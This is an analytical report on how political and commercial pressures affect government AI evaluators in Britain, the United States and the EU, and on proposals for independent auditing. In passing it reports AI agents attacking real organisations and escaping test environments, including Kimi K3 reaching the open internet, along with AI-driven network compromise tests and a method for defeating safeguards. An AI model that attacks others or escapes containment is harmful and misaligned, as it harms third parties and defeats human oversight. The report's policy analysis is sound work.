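In early 2025 the government planned to put the institute "on a statutory footing", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When an MP asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Parliament had still not passed such a law when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report lists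 the lack of a power to demand models among ten gaps in British protection against AI risks. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute disagrees with them about a model.

Because no act of Parliament defines the institute, ministers can rename it, move it or close it without a vote. The Food Standards Agency, by contrast, has a legal right to publish its advice to ministers. Companies also have leverage over the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warned in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat.

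### What ministers want from AI companies

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In a letter to Parliament, the government said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes would cover, and that the change matched public expectations. Three days before Kyle's speech, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised another part of the change, the institute's new partnership with the defence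 ministry's science laboratory.

On the day of Kyle's speech, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July 2025 it signed one with OpenAI, which said in the same agreement that it would explore investing in British data centres and share more technical information with the institute. In September, during President Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed a technology partnership that committed the institute and CAISI to work together. American companies announced investments in Britain worth £31 billion at the same time. The United States suspended the partnership that December in a wider trade dispute, partly over Britain's tax on digital services.

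Staff also move between the institute and the rest of government. Its director, Henry de Zoete, was the ministry's AI and investment adviser from March to August 2026, according to the government biography *Henry De Zoete*. He had advised Rishi Sunak when Sunak's government founded the institute. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) notes his earlier work for the Conservative minister Michael Gove. A Labour government appointed him as the ministry's adviser, so party loyalty is an unlikely reason for that appointment. A previous head came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the founding director left to run AI policy in the ministry, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These moves help findings reach decision-makers, but they also give the institute's leaders reasons to avoid embarrassing colleagues.

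If these incentives shaped what the institute published, each should have left a different mark.

| Incentive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Narrower remit since February 2025 | Plenty on hacking and weapons, little on discrimination or free speech |
| Agreements with AI companies | Mild findings about partners, with bad results kept private |
| Partnership with Washington | Harsh findings about Chinese models, mild ones about American models |
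| The prime minister's campaign for a global AI deal | Alarming findings, with the qualifications played down |

### The institute's record

The prediction about the remit is partly right. No post on the AI Security Institute's blog since February 2025 is about discrimination. But the institute has still worked on political topics. In September 2025 it published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, and that December it published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

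The institute's record contradicts the prediction that it would go easy on American partners. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken harmful action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*). The disclosure also embarrassed the institute, because its test environment had failed to contain the agents. In October it published security changes and an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on other people's software. A month earlier, it had reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attempts more often than earlier OpenAI models.

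A body that wanted to protect these companies would probably not have published this series. But the public sees only part of the institute's work. In December 2025 the institute said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. By then, the headlines and summaries on its blog had named only five models as the subject of an evaluation, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. It reported most of the rest as overall trends. Even in late 2026, no headline or summary named a Google model as the subject, although Google DeepMind is a partner. Google's models may have worried the testers less, or Google may not have agreed to publication.

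Some results are published long after the tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and compared this with a gap of six to ten months in "internal evaluations" from 2025. Staff may have held back the earlier figures because they were provisional, but until then the institute knew something about the AI race that the public did not.

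Companies often learn of a problem before the public does. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found many weaknesses that developers fixed before releasing their models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Telling the developer first protects users, but the public may never learn how serious the weaknesses were.

No published rule appears to say who makes the final decision on releasing a report. The director, officials in the ministry and the prime minister's office could each plausibly stop one, but no public evidence shows that any of them has. The institute has been slow to answer questions from Parliament. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July, and that the date it was then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

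### The hardest network, and what made it easier

The test that the institute published on 1 December 2026 used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an equipment fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

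GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The much-quoted figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in such tests.

Several conditions helped the models. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards and had no security team watching the network and responding to attacks, and a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in. The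 models had no internet access. The institute plans to test the next version from outside the network and from a foothold separately.

The institute itself disclosed the setup error, which an evaluator intent on alarming people might have left out. But De Zoete wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests, and that post did not mention the error or the missing defenders. The institute also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, so it sees a risk of understating their abilities too.

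This publication was a weak test of whether the institute would offend a partner, because OpenAI had already placed both GPT-6.2 models in its own top category of cyber risk, "Critical", on 17 November, and the institute's result supported that rating. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the public release, but published about two weeks after it. Customers could buy the model before they could read the government's findings, although OpenAI's own warning was available. The delay is not long for a test of this size. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute expects to test other companies' models, and until it does, this test cannot show whether OpenAI's are unusual.

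### A warning the prime minister wanted

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must keep control of AI. He called for countries to agree on this principle and wants an accord in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) at 3.14 that afternoon and, ten minutes later, AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated the day before. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

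The government gained from this warning, as Tony Blair's did in 2002, and used an official body's authority to give it. A letter saying that safety methods were adequate would have been much less useful to Burnham that afternoon. However, his office published the whole four-page letter, so readers could compare it with the prime minister's words on the same day. The warning is also hard to dismiss as exaggerated, because in February the institute had published a method for getting past the strongest safeguards that companies use. The coordinated release still shows that the prime minister's office can choose when some of the institute's advice becomes public.

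### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The two institutes can run the same tests separately and compare scores to check each other's work. They can also divide the tests between them, which saves time but means each score depends on one government.

Their assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looks more like a division of labour. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July. The British institute built one of the two main tests, a simulated network called The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Carnegie Mellon University built the other, ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript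 engine into working attacks. CAISI produced the charts and the comparison of American and Chinese models over time, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The assessment credits the tests to both institutes together, so outsiders cannot tell whether either repeated the other's work.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
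| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 (two best) |

Kimi K3 therefore clearly trailed. CAISI (2026) called the results preliminary, partly because how the model was hosted limited the tests. CAISI's estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

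Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "CAISI's latest report" showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". This was accurate, but he left out the British contribution and the most worrying result, which was that Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. No model had done so before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten. Kimi K3 did it three months later, and anyone would soon be able to download it.

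The assessment was also narrow, because the July tests measured only how well Kimi K3 attacked when told to. They could not have predicted that the model would escape from a test environment and reach the open internet, as it did in August according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

The joint assessment came out about six weeks after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Even if the halt did cover Chinese models, withholding the results may have been pointless, because the British partner had planned its own test of Kimi K3 and could have published alone. A partner that can publish alone makes suppression harder even if it never has to do so. But no joint assessment of an American model appeared in 2026, whereas two had appeared in 2024.

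### When a second government is a real check

Agreement between two governments is weaker evidence if they share a motive to exaggerate. Suppose each has a 19% chance of exaggerating how far a rival's model lags. If their errors are independent, both will exaggerate in 3.6% of cases (0.19 × 0.19). Suppose instead that a shared motive leads both to exaggerate 10% of the time, and that otherwise each has an independent 10% chance of exaggerating. Each government still exaggerates 19% of the time, but both do so in 10.9% of cases, about three times as often.

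Britain and the United States both see China as a rival, and they share intelligence and, in this case, the tests. Britain has no leading AI developer to promote, but it wants American investment. So when Britain agrees that a Chinese model trails American ones, that is weaker support than the same finding from a government with no stake in the contest. Even a neutral government's agreement would not settle the matter if it shared a mistaken assumption with the United States, as intelligence services in countries for and against the Iraq war did.

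The British institute's separate July study of open-weight models is a better check on CAISI than their joint report. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of frontier models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier in general capability and V4 Pro about eight. Hacking ability and general capability are different measures, so the numbers need not match, but they would probably differ more if CAISI had greatly exaggerated the gap.

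A second government helps most when it can publish findings the first would rather not. In the week of the Kimi K3 assessment, OpenAI models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that Washington and Beijing had spent the week disputing whose models people should use, when the most important news was what a model had done. The British institute's disclosure in August showed that it would publish bad news about American models. It might not be able to keep doing so after a serious quarrel with Washington or a developer, because it would need their cooperation to test the next model.

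### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine national governments and the European Union as founding members. The governments included Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. This mix could in principle dilute any one alliance's bias, but China was not a member.

By February 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name fits the network's work, which is mostly about evaluation methods. A joint exercise in July 2025, for example, examined how to test AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. In July 2026 members met in Seoul to discuss good practice in evaluation.

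Shared methods make it easier to notice when one government tests a rival's models differently from its own, but they do not oblige any member to repeat another's tests or publish the results. A member that found a mistake in an American or British report would have to decide on its own whether correcting an ally was worth the trouble.

### The European AI Office

The European Union gives its evaluator powers that the British and American evaluators lack. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. From August 2026 it could also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

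The law also limits officials' choice of which models to assess. If training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. This threshold is public, unlike the classified one that the US National Security Agency applies, and it is the same for American, Chinese and French companies.

But the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade deals. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. That November Lutnick linked lower American tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules. Unlike the European Food Safety Authority, the AI Office both assesses risks and acts on them, and it is part of an institution that also has to consider tariffs. Independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, but the Commission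 decides how to respond.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. This looks like a concession to Washington, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards firms needed were late. The proposal did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers. A few weeks later the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different digital law. The United States then denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law.

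The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes enforce its rules against an American company despite the threats, and the ban on Breton shows that officials may face personal consequences. Any effect of that pressure on AI enforcement would be hard to detect, because the office would probably either not open an investigation or accept a private promise instead of imposing a fine. Like British and American evaluators, the European office can soften or withhold a finding, but it can also decide not to use its powers, and the public could not question that decision without knowing what the office had found.

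## Proposals to protect AI evaluators from political pressure

Britain, the United States and the European Union all keep their AI evaluators inside governments that also try to attract AI companies or negotiate over trade. During 2026, American lawmakers, researchers and executives proposed ways to make evaluators more independent. Some proposals would give CAISI a firmer legal position, and others would move part of the work to private auditors or an industry-funded body.

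### Writing CAISI into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI without an act of Congress, so a Commerce Secretary can rename, shrink or close it. Lawmakers of both parties have drafted bills to establish it in law.

| Bill | What it would do for CAISI | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Establish it within NIST, with voluntary standards | Sent to committee, 26 February 2026 |
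| Great American AI Act (House) | Fund it and let it license private auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Establish it, with the budget left open | Approved by committee, 25 June 2026 |

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Senate bill, MeriTalk reported. A version passed the same committee in 2024 but never became law. The House bill that got furthest cleared its committee a week after it was introduced, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since then. Representative Jay Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much money CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

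Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. FedScoop reported that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times the budget the Associated Press reported in November, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). An official who appoints a director can normally dismiss one too, so the bill would not have protected Collin Burns in April. CAISI would also monitor foreign competitors, so its choice of what to evaluate could still lean towards them.

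The Senate bill includes another kind of protection, audits by an inspector general and by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The auditors could read internal emails and find out whether an official had asked staff to delay a report, though probably long afterwards.

Published summaries of the three bills describe standards, testing and funding, but not a right to publish like that of Britain's Food Standards Agency. Such a right would have given CAISI's director legal grounds to refuse the reported order in June to stop publishing.

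### Auditors whom the companies do not choose

The Great American AI Act would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their models' risks and hire an "independent verification organization" to check that they had done so properly, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI would license these private auditors. Cabinet secretaries could not rewrite the auditors' reports, but auditors who want a company to keep hiring them have a reason to be lenient.

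Suppose an audit pays $2 million, and a company rehires its auditor 90% of the time after a favourable report and 40% of the time after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor an expected $1 million (50% of $2 million) from the next contract alone.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI audit firms. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The clearinghouse, rather than the company, would decide which firm audits each model, so an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing its last client.

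An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that evaluators report more accurately when the organisations they evaluate don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some factories to be randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The economists also had some readings checked again, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Smoke readings are also much easier to check than judgements about an AI model.

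The opt-in fee is a weak point because a company that expects a bad audit can stay out. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, have made federal agencies less independent. Their memo cites the auditing of company accounts as a model, in which an independent board oversees the auditors under government supervision. Compulsory fees fund that board, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Wall Street regulator, appoints its members. In June 2021, months after a change of president, the SEC removed the board's chairman.

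### An industry-funded watchdog

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan on 14 July 2026. It borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers with the industry's money and under the SEC's supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) sets out how an AI equivalent would work:

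- Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release.
- Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.
- Most board members would be independent, and Hassabis suggested Turing Award winners, who hold computing's highest prize.

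The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found a major risk, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

Compulsory testing would largely settle which models are evaluated, because every new frontier model would face the same tests regardless of its country of origin. Control of the budget would also pass from ministers to the companies, which would be paying for a body whose rules could delay their own products. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had broadly similar ideas. Their agreement made the plan easier to adopt, but it is also a reason to look closely at who would write the tests, because a month of testing would be harder on a new competitor than on three leading companies.

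Giving a board the power to coordinate a slowdown would mix risk assessment with risk management. If the board knew that a bad result might halt a whole industry, it would have a motive to play the result down, much as Southwood's working party played down the danger of vaccines made with cattle serum because it feared a panic.

Hassabis left the chief executive's post within weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

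### Cleared outsiders for secret tests

A private auditor may not be allowed to see the classified hacking tests that the National Security Agency (NSA) runs under Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu criticised this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because no outside expert can catch a mistake.

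Liu proposed that the Defense Department designate existing federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. The centres would check the tests, and government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud computing services for federal use.

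The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department pays for much of their work and would choose which of them took part. It also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the centres might hesitate to contradict it about that company. They could still improve on the CIA's work on Iraq's aluminium tubes, where contractors received only the agency's own material, but they would need the full evidence and the right to record a dissent.

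Liu also recommends that NIST consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to powerful models. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot. A company that met them but got no access could ask why, and a competitor could point out a partner that did not meet them.

### The auditors due by 31 December

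The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these proposals with a date. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

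The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By the end of the year, each is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

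Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Companies don't have to name the auditor, and the published commitments don't require anyone to show the report to the government or the public. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, noted that companies face no penalties for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover.

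The commitments also do not define what makes an auditor independent. Before the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to control their own reports and disclose their methods, findings and access. It would also bar AI companies from owning evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or paying them according to their findings.

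Even those conditions leave gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the employment check in the forum's longer standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. Britain's AI Security Institute faces the same pressure.

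Some auditors also want rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argued that careful firms need protection from careless ones that undercut them. Both pieces come from people whose firms sell audits and would gain from accreditation that kept out cheaper competitors. Still, the incentive they describe is real, because a company that only has to hire someone by 31 December can hire the least demanding firm.

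The government does not choose the auditors, but it has some involvement. Emil Michael, who wrote the Defense Department's risk assessment of Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with Anthropic and the other five.

### Which entry points each proposal would close

The table judges whether each design would keep ministers and their officials out at the six points where politics can enter an evaluation.

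| Entry point | CAISI bills | Clearinghouse | FINRA-style body | Cleared research centres | Accord auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing subjects | No | Partly | Yes, if tests are compulsory | No | Yes |
| Tests and comparisons | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Weighing evidence | No | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Wording the summary | No | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Publishing | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No public report |
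| Staff and money | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No | Yes |

The accord's auditors are protected from political pressure only because each company holds the influence over them that ministers otherwise would. The clearinghouse comes closest to limiting both kinds of influence, because companies would pay without choosing the auditor and officials would oversee the audit firms without writing their reports. It would limit them more reliably if the fee were compulsory.

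### Publishing without helping attackers

None of the five designs clearly guarantees publication. Requiring everything to be published would be dangerous, because a full report on a model's hacking ability may describe attacks that still work. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments even with developers and researchers, as Senator Ted Budd's office pointed out in its letter.

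One compromise is to publish results after a fixed delay. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker 90 days to fix it, then publish the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed. Before testing begins, an evaluator could set a similar period, so that nobody could extend it because the result was embarrassing. The delay would have to be short, because open-weight models soon catch up with frontier models in hacking ability. On the British institute's figures, a warning held back for six months might appear when anyone could already download a model with the same ability.

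Another option is a redacted report that gives the scores, the comparisons and the evaluator's confidence but leaves out the methods of attack. Redaction could remove doubts along with secrets, as happened in the American white paper on Iraq in 2002. Officials who remove secrets should therefore be able to delete passages but not rewrite them, and should mark every deletion so that readers know something is missing.

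Outsiders with security clearance could then read both versions and state publicly whether the short one is fair. The Senate committee did this for the Iraq white paper, but it reported 21 months after publication, well after the war had begun. The research centres in Liu's proposal could do it within days. Someone other than the agency under review would need to choose the readers, or officials could pick sympathetic ones.

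Evaluators could also publish a register that lists completed tests without their results. Outsiders don't know which models most of CAISI's evaluations covered. Suppose a register showed ten tests of Chinese models and ten of American ones, but the agency had published nine reports on the Chinese models and one on the American ones. Readers could see the imbalance without learning anything confidential. Evaluators could leave unreleased models off the register until their release.

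### The case against independence

The NSA knows which foreign hackers are active and what tools they use. An evaluator needs this information to judge how much a model would help those hackers, and an independent body might not get it. It could then measure what a model can do but would have to guess at the harm. Research centres with security clearance lessen this problem, but only by staying close to the government.

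Independent evaluators may also have less influence. Officials can ignore a report from an organisation they don't know, while Britain's institute can reach the prime minister through its own chief technology officer. The Red Book committee rejected a separate organisation for chemical risks partly for this reason. Publishing may partly solve the problem, since some fiscal councils seem to have made government forecasts more honest just by publishing rival ones. An independent evaluator bound to secrecy couldn't do this, so it could end up with no public audience and little influence over officials.

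Private bodies are not necessarily less biased than government ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

One objection to an industry-funded watchdog is that voters cannot remove its board, as they can a government that misjudges AI. This objection is strong against a body that could keep a model off the market or slow the whole industry, as Hassabis proposed, but much weaker against one that only publishes risk estimates. Ministers would still decide whether to restrict a model. They could overrule the evaluator but would have to explain why, as British ministers promised to do when they reject the Food Standards Agency's advice.
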